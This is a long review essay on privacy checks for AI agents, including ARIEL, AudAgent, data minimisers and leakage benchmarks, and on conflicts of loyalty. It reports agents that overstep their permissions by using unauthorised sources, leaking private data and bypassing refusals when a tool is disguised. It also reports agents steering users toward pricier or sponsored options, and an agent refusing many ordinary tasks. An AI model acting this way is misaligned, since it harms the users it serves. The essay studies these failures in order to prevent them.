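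Other people's decisions are more useful than demographics for predicting a person's decisions. In the study by Wu and colleagues, collaborative filtering alone was right 83.3% of the time. But it needs some of the person's own decisions to find similar people, so it can add to precedents but not replace them. The language model also tended to follow collaborative filtering's recommendations even when they were wrong.

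### How preferences change

Precedents go out of date. Fawaz and colleagues took three surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center, from 2014, 2019 and 2023, and used the answers in one to predict the spread of answers in a later one. They scored the overlap between the predicted and real answers from 0 to 1. For privacy behaviour, profiles from 2019 scored 0.782 on the 2023 survey, as good as profiles from 2023 itself. Profiles from 2014 scored only 0.676. (The paper describes the step from 2014 to 2019 as a good match too, but its own figures for behaviour show a drop, from 0.817 to 0.716.)

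Attitudes lasted longer. Profiles based on attitudes in 2014 scored 0.808 when predicting behaviour in 2023. Fawaz and colleagues suggest building a profile on attitudes and regularly updating it with recent decisions. That seems sensible, but these scores describe whole populations and don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

The Vermont students' answers suggest the same. In 2023 and 2024, 62% of them said they kept their social media accounts private, while a study at another university in the north-eastern United States found that 33% of students had private Facebook profiles in 2007. The earlier study recorded the settings on students' profiles, while the Vermont students described their social media accounts in general. Because the studies also covered different people, the comparison shows at most a change in habits between generations of students.

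One person can also become more guarded on one service and less guarded on another. Xu and Li interviewed a participant who had joined social media at 13, posted freely, and later hid many of the posts. The same participant was wary of ChatGPT at first but had since shared so much with it that they said, "I don't really have any hesitation". An agent learning from the ChatGPT conversations would record that this person is willing to share, when they may just have concluded that it was too late to be careful.

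Using an agent may change what people want. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief, and talking about feelings isn't the same as approving a data request. But if the effect carries over, an agent will have partly shaped some of the precedents it relies on. It should therefore at least record the date of each precedent and ask again when a permission is old, for example from three years ago.

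### Choices that nobody considered

The accuracy figures for precedents and predictions all measure whether the model gives the same answer as the person. If someone approves a request out of habit, a model that also approves it is counted as correct. For example, a model can predict with near certainty that someone will click "accept" on a cookie banner, but that doesn't show whether they thought about the choice.

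Zhang, Guo and Li showed that people can approve an agent's message with little thought. They gave each of 300 people an everyday writing task, such as replying to their mother's message about work or posting a life update for colleagues. Participants wrote their own version, then compared it with an AI agent's version, which revealed something sensitive, such as confidential work information or the person's money troubles. Before anyone had mentioned privacy, almost half preferred the agent's version or thought both were good.

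The researchers then pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to reveal them. By the participants' own ratings, harmful disclosures rose from 15.7% in the versions they had written to 38.4% in the versions they preferred, or 55% counting those who liked both versions. Only 28.3% of participants both chose their own, less revealing version and mentioned privacy as a reason. Others chose based on style, for instance because the agent's wording was catchier.

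These figures show that approving a message is weak evidence of wanting to share everything in it. An agent that stored each approval as a precedent would have learned that it could tell colleagues about a person's debts, even though the people who gave the approval later called the disclosure harmful. The figures don't measure how often agents leak, because Zhang, Guo and Li picked agent replies that they knew contained leaks.

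People also change their answers when asked to look again. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants the model's decisions and the reasons for them. When the model had disagreed with a participant, the participant now preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. Some had probably missed something at first, while others may have been persuaded by a plausible explanation. Either way, about half of those original decisions were a poor basis for deciding the next request. Groschupp and colleagues also found that following people's preferences strictly can make decisions less safe, because people tend to allow too much.

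This is the strongest reason to prefer rules to precedents, even though precedents often predict better. Someone who writes "never for advertising" has at least thought about advertising. An agent could give priority first to such rules, then to decisions the person has confirmed on review, and treat quick approvals as weak evidence.

### Which privacy agents people want

People do seem to want help. Xu and Li based their nine imagined privacy agents on 12 interviews, and each participant in the survey described earlier rated and ranked three. The favourite, ranked first by 21 of the 37 people who saw it, would search for what strangers can find out about a person and suggest ways to make that person's accounts harder to link. Another of the top three would delete a person's past inputs at intervals the person chooses.

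Two of the top three tools would act without supervision, and the favourite would ask its user to confirm key decisions. Two tools that only summarised or advised got the lowest effectiveness scores, a median of 3 out of 5. Several participants expected an AI to make fewer mistakes than they would. A minority worried about putting so much in one place.

Participants were less enthusiastic about tools that act before a person's data is shared, which is when a preference check acts. Five of the six lowest-ranked ideas worked at that stage. The survey is only indirect evidence about demand for a preference check, because none of the nine ideas answered companies' requests for data and participants were judging storyboards in which the tool always worked. Still, it suggests that people notice a privacy problem more readily once they can see what they have already shared.

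Cleaning up afterwards would suit people whose preferences change or who approved something without thinking. It works well for a person's own posts, because an agent can delete or hide them using the same screens as its user, then check that they are gone. But Xu and Li acknowledge that nobody outside a company can easily confirm that it has deleted data from its servers.

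## Can an agent judge a data request correctly?

An agent with a good record of what its user wants can still apply that record wrongly. It may recognise a request for data but give the wrong answer, for example by sending a traveller's passport number when the traveller wanted to be asked first. It may also disclose information without considering whether it should. When telling a hotel that the traveller will arrive late, it might add that the cause is a medical appointment, though the hotel never asked for a reason.

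### Norms, past decisions and logic

The simplest way for an agent to check a request is to ask a language model whether most people would find the sharing appropriate. Developers can help the model by giving it general norms, such as "smart-home assistants should not pass data to advertising agencies." This method works from the first day because it needs no information about the user, but it gives every user the same answer.

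Developers can instead put the user's past decisions into the prompt and have the model infer from them how to answer a new request. This tailors the answers to the user, but the model may infer a pattern that isn't there. Its explanation may also differ from how it reached the answer, so the user can't rely on the explanation to find out what went wrong.

Flemings and colleagues designed a method called ARIEL to avoid these problems. It still uses a language model to interpret the request, but applies fixed rules to decide. ARIEL allows or refuses a request only if the user's past decisions logically imply that answer, and otherwise asks the user.

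### How ARIEL works

ARIEL represents a request as a set of five parts, taken from contextual integrity:

R = {d, u, s, r, t}

Here d is the data, u the user, s the sender, r the recipient and t the transmission principle. The agent's memory holds requests that the user has already judged, in the same form, each with the label "appropriate" or "inappropriate". ARIEL then works as follows:

1. Before any new request arrives, a language model builds an "ontology" for each part except the user. This is a ranked list of levels, from least to most risky. Data runs from harmless to highly sensitive, and recipients run from most to least trusted. The model takes the order from the user's past decisions where it can. If the user allowed something for parents and refused it for friends, parents rank as more trusted. Elsewhere the model relies on general norms.
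2. When a request arrives, ARIEL finds past requests that differ from it in at most one part.
3. The model assigns the two differing values to levels in the ontology.
4. Fixed rules test whether the past decision carries over. An approval carries over to a new request at the same level or a lower one, and a refusal to one at the same level or a higher one.
5. Each decision that carries over counts as one vote, and the majority wins. If there are no votes, or there is a tie, ARIEL escalates the request to the user.

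In symbols, let R′ be a past request, and let R ≤ R′ mean that no part of R is at a higher level than the same part of R′. The entailment test is:

(R′, appropriate) ⇒ (R, appropriate) if R ≤ R′

(R′, inappropriate) ⇒ (R, inappropriate) if R′ ≤ R

Suppose a bank asks for a Social Security number to open an account, and the user has made one earlier decision about the same bank and the same purpose. Part of the number is less sensitive than all of it, so the rules give these results:

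| Earlier decision | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | Partial number | Allow |
| Approved a partial number | Full number | Ask |
| Refused a partial number | Full number | Refuse |
| Refused the full number | Partial number | Ask |

Consent to the full number therefore includes consent to a partial one, but not the reverse. The user can also see which earlier decision produced the answer.

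The logic is sound, but it depends on the model's levels. An approval carries over within a level, so if the model put the partial and full numbers on the same level, a user who approved sending part of the number would also allow the agent to send all of it. This could easily happen. Gemini 2.5 Pro built one ontology with only six levels to cover every kind of data, one of which covered "sensitive personal and location information".

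The voting could also override an explicit refusal. One person in the smart-home survey would let almost everyone at home see their ride-sharing destinations, but not their partner. If the model still ranked a partner as more trusted than a housemate or a visitor, the approvals for housemates and visitors would carry over to the partner and outvote the refusal. Flemings and colleagues mention that ARIEL could escalate whenever past decisions conflict, which seems much safer.

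### How often each method is right

Flemings and colleagues tested the methods on 500 people from an existing survey about smart-home assistants and 302 from another about sharing students' data. For each person, they used 60 answers as past decisions and had the agent judge ten more requests, for a total of 5,000 smart-home requests and 3,020 education requests. They ran the test with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B. All four date from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

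They scored approvals and refusals separately, using a measure called F1. For approvals, F1 combines the share of the agent's approvals that the user agreed with and the share of the user's approvals that the agent found. A perfect score is 100. These are the results for GPT-5:

| Method | Smart home: approvals | Smart home: refusals | Education: approvals | Education: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
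| The model's own sense of norms | 27.1 | 78.3 | 62.9 | 55.6 |
| A list of general norms | 58.4 | 71.1 | 51.2 | 69.2 |
| Past decisions | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| Past decisions, may answer "undetermined" | 80.0 | 91.1 | 74.4 | 83.2 |
| ARIEL | 87.4 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

General norms are a poor guide to what a particular person will accept, and that person's past decisions are a much better one. ARIEL's most striking result is on education approvals, where the gap to a perfect score fell 40.6%, from 25.6 points to 15.2.

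However, ARIEL's scores leave out the requests it escalated. With GPT-5, it escalated 24% of the smart-home requests and 47% of the education requests. On the education requests ARIEL decided, GPT-5 prompted with past decisions scored 82.0 for approvals, so ARIEL cut the error by only about 16%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the smart-home requests, the two methods scored 0.2 points apart.

For large models, then, most of ARIEL's advantage comes from identifying which requests to hand back. This is still useful because language models do it badly. When GPT-5 could answer "undetermined", it did so for only 59 of the 3,020 education requests. The requests that ARIEL handed back were harder, since GPT-5 scored only 65.3 on approvals among them. ARIEL's logic helps small models more. It raised Gemma's score on education approvals from 63.4 to 80.4, which matters for people who want the check to run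 on their own device.

ARIEL still makes mistakes on the requests it decides. Judging by GPT-5's scores, about one decision in eight was wrong for education and one in thirteen for smart homes. Flemings and colleagues looked at 20 mistakes by the Gemini version. Ten came from badly ordered levels, often because the user had made only one or two decisions about, for example, a housemate. Five came from assigning a value to the wrong level, and in the other five the user had contradicted their earlier decisions.

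Someone with no past decisions would get only questions from ARIEL. The surveys also didn't cover AI agents, and people may decide differently when an agent shares their data.

ARIEL also assumes that requests are honest. Flemings and colleagues leave other parts of the system to detect fake or manipulative requests, much as an app store vets developers before anyone installs their apps. If a booking service says it needs a passport number for "the airline's identity check" but wants it for a customer profile, ARIEL will treat the request like an honest one.

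### Whether agents share only what a task needs

ARIEL receives each request already divided into five parts. An agent writing an email gets no such structured request, so it must notice for itself when a detail from the user's mail, calendar or notes does not belong in the message.

Researchers test agents' judgment by giving them ordinary tasks in a simulated workspace and counting how often they share private information with the wrong person. In the PrivacyLens tests of 2024, two strong models leaked information in 26% and 39% of cases, even when told to protect privacy. Those models are now out of date, but newer agents fail such tests too.

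Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of them. In one run, a user going out for a while asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent sent all 12, including the vet, the plumber and the dry cleaner.

Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 13.7% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, though both shared the information the task required in more than 80%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it declined to act in 41.9%. An agent's ability to complete tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether it will leak information.

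In October 2026, a larger test, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 agents 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, WhatsApp and Booking. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software around the model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different framework, OpenClaw. Repeating each task five times raised the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so an agent that handles a task safely once may leak the next time.

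Agents were best at protecting data that anyone would recognise as sensitive:

| Type of data | Average share leaked |
|---|---|
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Social Security numbers | 29.4% |
| Credit card information | 17.1% |

This is bad news for the traveller, whose itinerary is more likely to leak than their card number.

Both teams selected tasks that make oversharing likely, so none of these rates measures how often agents leak in everyday use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked. They also worded the instructions to invite too much detail, for example by asking for a briefing that could stand on its own. Goel and Gurevych say readers should use their rates to rank agents, not to estimate real-world risk.

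An agent with memory has more personal information to leak. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a small demonstration with Google's Gemini, the assistant wrote emails to other people and included remembered personal details that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 71% of the remembered details leaked at least once. The leaked details included a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Here too, identifiers mostly did not leak.

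An agent can also reveal information through its actions. *SPILLage* (2026) followed 1,080 runs of web agents on live shopping sites and found five times as much oversharing through behaviour as through text. For example, if an agent buying a coat filters the results by maternity sizes, the shop can infer that the customer may be pregnant without requesting that information. A preference check that examines only data requests would miss this.

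At least some leaks are easy to prevent. Before three agents wrote anything, Goel and Gurevych had them name the recipient and state what would be appropriate to tell that person. Among the runs in which the agents attempted the task, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The agents also included the information they were supposed to share in 86.3% of scenarios, up from 63.2%. When a separate model edited the agents' messages afterwards, it removed so much that only 22.5% still served their purpose. That model had not been given the task, so it couldn't tell which details were needed. A check outside the agent's own model, such as the one Kochar and colleagues recommend for sensitive disclosures, therefore needs access to the user's request.

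### Giving the agent less to share

A data minimiser is software that removes any data a task doesn't need. It can do this before the agent's model receives the data, so that the agent can't leak what was removed, or before the data goes to someone else.

Many agents send everything on the screen, including notifications and login codes, to a model in the cloud. *Minim* (2026) describes a tool that runs on the user's device and limits what is sent. It scores each item on the screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it, then keeps the item, replaces it with something vaguer, or removes it.

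Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, built a stricter system for data from fitness trackers. When a user asks an agent about last night's sleep, a language model that never sees the data turns the question into a query. Ordinary code checks the query against the permissions the user gave that agent for that purpose. It then computes the result and releases the least detailed version that answers the question. The agent might receive a flag, such as "below your usual level", instead of six weeks of heart rate readings.

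In 300 privacy tests, agents using this system leaked once, and the figure they leaked was made up. Agents given the whole record leaked in 55% of runs. The comparison somewhat favors the system, because in every test it had withheld the figures that counted as leaks, so the agents using it had nothing real to disclose. The newest models hardly leaked in any setup. Kodathala and colleagues work for a company in the field, but they also report that the system did worse on an outside set of answerable questions, where its answers were right 50% of the time, against 56% for agents with the full record.

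*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) presents software that takes an agent's calls to outside services and removes, shortens or generalises whatever the service doesn't need. Across 307 calls, it reduced a measure of privacy loss by 81% to 92%, and every call remained valid. It typically takes less than two milliseconds, so it could run on everything an agent sends.

Giving an agent too little data can backfire if it can look elsewhere. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fetched missing details from sources they could reach but had no permission to use. The average unauthorised disclosure rate was about 37%, and a check just before submission removed over 96% of these disclosures.

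A minimiser checks whether a task needs a piece of data, while a preference check tests whether sharing it fits the person's stated wishes. If the airline needs a passport number, a minimiser will allow the agent to share it, even though this traveller wanted to be asked first. It would also withhold a frequent-flyer number that the booking doesn't strictly need, even if the traveller is happy to share it. A minimiser makes a good default, which the person's stated preferences can then tighten or relax.

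### Checking actions against a policy

Another approach is to monitor what the agent does without changing the agent itself. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that compares an agent's actions with a company's privacy policy, rules the user has written, or both.

AudAgent has four language models read the policy and list what it permits for each type of data. It keeps only the types that at least three of them found. While the agent works, a program on the user's computer looks for personal data in everything the agent sends and receives. AudAgent matches this data to the policy's terms, so that an email address counts as "contact information", and checks whether the policy allows that use. It can warn the user or block the action.

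In one test, a user asked an agent to find contact details for a friend called Bob. The company's policy allowed the agent to use Bob's data, but the user had added a rule against giving personal email addresses to outside tools. The agent tried to send Bob's email address to a search service, and AudAgent flagged the attempt.

Another test showed why an agent's own caution is not enough. Zheng and colleagues asked four agents to look up a Social Security number with a web search tool, and all four refused. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, only the agent using GPT-4o still refused. The one using DeepSeek warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the ones using Claude and Gemini went ahead. AudAgent blocked the number in every case, because its built-in rule applies to the data regardless of how the tool is described.

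AudAgent took nearly four seconds to start, then added at most about half a second to a task. Its main weakness is that it can block only the data it recognises. It found 75% of the personal data in one set of 100 examples, and only 52% in a harder set. Data with a fixed format, such as a Social Security number, is easier to recognise than personal details in an ordinary sentence, such as "the clinic moved my scan to Friday".

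AudAgent also classifies every purpose as only "relevant" or "irrelevant". It could enforce the traveller's rule about passport numbers, but it would have difficulty distinguishing between a phone number sent to receive news of a cancelled flight and the same number sent to receive car-hire offers.

### When the agent should ask

ARIEL asks the user about a data request when their past decisions don't determine the answer. It does this regardless of how much harm a wrong decision could do, so it treats a hobby and a passport number alike. A rule based on expected harm would fix this.

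Let p be the probability that the user would approve the request. Let L be the cost of a wrong disclosure, B the cost of a wrong refusal, and c the cost of interrupting the user. The agent's three options then have these expected costs:

- allow: (1 − p)L
- refuse: pB
- ask: c

The agent should allow, refuse or ask, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Allowing has a lower expected loss than asking when p is above 1 − c/L, and refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below c/B. With L = 50, B = 5 and c = 1, the agent should allow only when p is above 0.98, refuse only when p is below 0.2, and ask in between. At p = 0.9, for instance, the expected loss is 5 for allowing, 4.5 for refusing and 1 for asking.

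The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the thresholds move:

| Request | L | B | c | Refuse below | Allow above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobby | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A phone number | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A passport number | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| A passport number, with the traveller asleep | 50 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Waking someone is very disruptive, so in the last row the agent asks much less often and mostly refuses instead. If c rose above about 4.5, the agent should never ask. It would then allow the request if p were above L/(L + B), or 0.91, and refuse it otherwise.

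For sensitive data, current methods fall short of these thresholds. The predictor by Wu and colleagues was right only 94.4% of the time, even on its most confident cases. ARIEL doesn't produce a probability. If about 85% of its approvals were right, which would fit its score on the education requests, sending a passport number on its approval would have an expected loss of 7.5, compared with 1 for asking. So an agent should nearly always ask about a passport number unless the user has written a rule that covers it. For hobbies and music tastes, the agent's guesses are already good enough.

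### Whether people catch the agent's mistakes

The rule relies on users answering correctly when asked. This is doubtful, because almost half of the participants in the experiment by Zhang, Guo and Li accepted an agent's draft that revealed something sensitive.

Of the participants, 63.7% said they would rather review a message before the agent sent it. Participants mostly worried about problems other than privacy, such as factual errors or a tone that didn't sound like them. Only 15.3% raised privacy as a concern before they had seen the draft, and this rose to 36.7% after the researchers pointed out the sensitive details.

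Real users might do worse than the participants, who probably thought harder about what belonged in the message because they had written their own version first. But the participants were choosing the draft they preferred, and nobody had told them to look for private details. A question like "The hotel wants your passport number. Send it?" is much harder to misread than a finished email with an "approve" button.

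Later work suggests that people also disagree when they do look for leaks. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared pairs of messages written by agents and marked any that leaked sensitive information. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The situations were fictional, so some people may have missed a leak that others saw. But they probably also disagreed about what counts as a leak, which is another reason general norms can't replace a person's own preferences.

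After giving a first answer, participants in that study saw a list of the information in each message, with no comment on whether it was private, and could change their answers. An agent could show its user a similar list before sending an email.

The expected-cost rule changes when users are inattentive. Suppose a user, when asked, approves half of the disclosures that they would reject on reflection. The expected cost of asking is then c + (1 − p)L/2, because some wrong disclosures still get through. With the original numbers, the agent should ask only when p is between about 0.87 and 0.96, instead of between 0.2 and 0.98. Asking an inattentive user protects sensitive data poorly, so below 0.87 the agent should refuse and let the user overrule it if the refusal causes trouble.

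### What the agent cannot check

All these methods examine data before or as it leaves the user's side, so none of them can verify whether the recipient keeps to its stated purpose. ARIEL compares the purpose written in the request with purposes the user has accepted before, but cannot check whether the stated purpose is true. AudAgent records how long data is kept, but it measures this by when the data next appears in the agent's own traffic, which does not show what the search service has stored.

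The data may also pass through companies that the agent never checked, even when the agent doesn't delegate work to another agent. Kochar and colleagues point out that some agents reach their language model through a routing service such as OpenRouter, which can read the prompts it forwards. The traveller's preferences may not cover such a service, because the traveller doesn't know it is there.

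Even a perfect check can therefore be followed by a use the traveller forbade. The agent may correctly give the hotel a phone number for news about the booking. If the hotel passes the number to a timeshare sales team three months later, the agent's log will still show a correct decision.

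## Does the agent serve its user?

An agent can understand a data request perfectly and still answer it in someone else's interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty, a legal duty to act in another person's interest and avoid conflicts with it. The user may never find out, because they don't know the lower offer existed.

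The same could happen with data. An agent whose maker earns money from a hotel chain might approve the chain's requests for phone numbers more readily than a rival's, and each approval would look reasonable by itself.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists analyse such cases with the principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for them. For example, a traveller may rely on a human travel agent to find a ticket. The travel agent knows of fares the traveller hasn't seen, which is hidden information. The traveller can't watch how carefully the travel agent searches, which is hidden action. Their aims also differ, because the travel agent earns a larger commission on a more expensive ticket. If the commission were the same on every ticket, the traveller would have much less reason to worry about what they can't see.

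People manage the problem by tying pay to results, checking up on the agent, or using a different one next time. The law also helps. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out that people can trust lawyers and estate agents with little oversight because these professionals are accountable and have fiduciary duties, the duties of care and loyalty that come with a position of trust.

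Hidden information and hidden action carry over easily to software. An AI agent may search 200 flights and show its user five, and the user sees neither the other 195 nor the reasons for leaving them out. The agent also has access to information about its user that a travel agent wouldn't have, because the user has connected it to an inbox and a calendar.

An agent's behavior can diverge from its user's interests because the company that makes or runs it has its own interests and can build them into the product. Training can also leave a model with habits that nobody chose and that don't suit the user. Unlike a human agent, the software isn't motivated by commissions or bonuses, and it can't be sued.

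### Dearer flights for wealthier users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) looked for habits of this sort without assuming anything about an agent's intentions. They gave agents information about a user, recorded the prices of what the agents recommended, and checked whether the prices changed with the user's wealth.

They tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families on three kinds of purchase: a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan, and a place on a computer science PhD programme. For each purchase, the agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The flights cost from $91 to $883, and the insurance plans from $85 to $1,350 a month. Every user faced the same prices, so an agent could affect the cost only through the options it recommended.

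The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of these five attributes had two possible values, and there was one user for every combination. Each of the 16 wealthy users therefore had a counterpart who was short of money but otherwise the same.

The users made four types of request: a neutral one, one for the cheapest option, one for the best quality, and one with a firm limit, such as a flight under $200. In some runs the agent had no information about the user, in others it could look up a profile, and in others it could read some or all of ten emails. The researchers ran about 325,000 trials in total.

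They measured what they call the discrimination gap:

Δ = E[p(r) | wealthy] − E[p(r) | low-income]

Here p(r) is the average price of the five recommendations, and E is the average over users and trials. A gap of zero means wealthy and low-income users got equally expensive recommendations.

Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to wealthier users in every kind of purchase for which they gave enough valid answers. These are the gaps for four models, with the insurance figures per month:

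| Model | Flights: full profile | Flights: finances hidden | Flights: employment hidden | Insurance: full profile | Insurance: finances hidden | Insurance: employment hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $122 | −$14 | $171 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $191 | −$1 | $210 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $217 | −$3 | $246 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $284 | −$9 | $317 |

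Most of the price gap between wealthy and low-income users came from the agents recommending more expensive options to the wealthy. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about its user, the agents recommended flights costing $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for low-income users. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less.

The agents could also work out a user's wealth from emails. One email about a tax return mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or a wage of $31,400, and the subject line was the same in both versions. Agents that could see only the subject lines showed no significant gap. When they could read the whole inbox, the gap for flights averaged about a third of the gap with the profile.

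Limiting how much an agent could read sometimes made the results worse. With a limit of two emails, the flight gap for Claude Opus 4.8 was $248, larger than with the full profile. Under the same limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials, although the user had only asked for a flight.

### When steering is against the user

A price gap does not prove that anyone is worse off. Someone with plenty of money may prefer a direct flight in a better seat, and someone short of money may be glad the agent started with the cheap fares. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this. Their experiment measured prices, not users' satisfaction, so the effect on users' welfare is ambiguous for neutral requests.

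It is much harder to defend the agents when the user has asked for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users, a gap of $208. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the gaps were $21 and $20. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. (The paper's discussion describes the $208 as the amount above the cheapest option, but it is the difference between the two groups.)

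Priyanshu and colleagues also see a breach of contextual integrity whenever an agent uses an email about a pension to choose a flight, even if the user likes the flight. This view is more debatable, because some people connect their inbox so that the agent will learn about them, while others only want it to find their booking references.

The sizes of the gaps warrant some caution because the invented users were all either wealthy or in financial trouble, and each trial was a single request. The agents also only made recommendations, so a person shown five flights could still pick the cheapest. An agent that buys the ticket itself would remove that choice.

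### What a preference check would miss

In this experiment, no service requested or received the user's financial data, so a preference check that examines only outside requests would have had nothing to check. The agent's own use of the data harmed the user. A person's preferences therefore have to cover that use too, with a rule such as "don't look at my finances when you shop for me".

Such a rule would have worked well on the profiles, where hiding the financial data brought most of the gaps close to zero. Hiding employment data usually widened the gaps, by 40% for GPT-5.5 on insurance, and hiding health or neighbourhood data mostly left them in place. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the other attributes had been diluting the financial signal. A traveller who blocked access to their job title to stop the agent from guessing their salary could get more expensive recommendations than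 before.

But the profiles kept finances in one labelled field. In a real inbox, software would have to recognise signs of someone's wealth in tax letters, invitations and receipts before it could hide them. Finding them is similar to finding personal details in ordinary sentences, which AudAgent often missed.

When users set a firm price limit, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues think an agent may read "cheapest" as the cheapest option this user would consider, whereas a $200 limit means the same thing for every user. This supports the case for fixed terms, because a few lines of ordinary code can compare a fare with a limit before the agent buys anything.

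### Advertising and makers' own products

Commercial assistants increasingly have paying advertisers, unlike the agents in that experiment, which nobody paid to recommend expensive flights. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. In August, its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

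*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it labels the ads, keeps them separate and does not let them influence ChatGPT's answers. The available evidence is consistent with this. An outside audit found that ChatGPT shows its ads separately, below the answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented product that auctions places inside the generated text. The paper lists ads for ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, but not for Plus, which OpenAI extended dots to in December.

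OpenAI still has a reason to want its users' data even if it keeps ads separate from answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that infers a person's intent over several turns of conversation before it chooses an ad. OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which let someone who clicks on an ad talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors. That person may tell the agent things they would never type into a form. A company with this business could hardly offer an agent under the Forum's rules for Valexander, which forbid Valexander's income from depending on the services it deals with.

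Ads can also reach an agent through its tools. When an agent searches a shop over MCP, the results may include paid items, and the user sees the "sponsored" label only if the model includes it in its answer. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such ads on 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers in November 2026. They found signs of advertising on only 579, or 0.57%, though they could not test servers that require a login.

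The ads they found were badly labelled. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. Another 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. About two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a separate field in MCP results for this information, which the app itself would display regardless of what the model wrote. A preference check could read the same field, for example to enforce a rule against sending data to companies that pay for placement.

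A company may also favour its own business. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), discusses Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, which buys from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon can collect data on each of these purchases, and customers don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

Agents sometimes favour their makers even when nobody has asked them to. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents had to choose a company's software kit for calling an AI model. Claude chose the kit made by Anthropic, its own developer, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost always. When the testers told each agent that the rival product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. The bias might come from training data rather than a commercial plan, but it would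 serve a customer who wanted the better product just as badly.

### Models told to favour sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a company asks its assistant to favour sponsors. They set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site and suggested, but did not require, that the models favour certain airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

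Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Telling a model to serve only the customer often lowered the rate, but raised it for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, often to more than 90%. Users therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "act in my interest" to prevent these recommendations.

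Wealth mattered here as well. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. To find out why, Wu and colleagues ran further trials in which they varied the user's wealth and the airline's commission, and fitted a model of whose interests the assistant was weighing:

U_user = V − c/w

U_company = B + r × c

U_agent = β × U_user + γ × U_company

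V is what the flight is worth to the user, c is its price and w is the user's wealth. B is the company's basic profit on a sale and r is its commission rate. The weights β and γ are how strongly the assistant responds to the user's interests and to the company's. The chance of a sponsored recommendation also depends on a baseline tendency, which Wu and colleagues call α.

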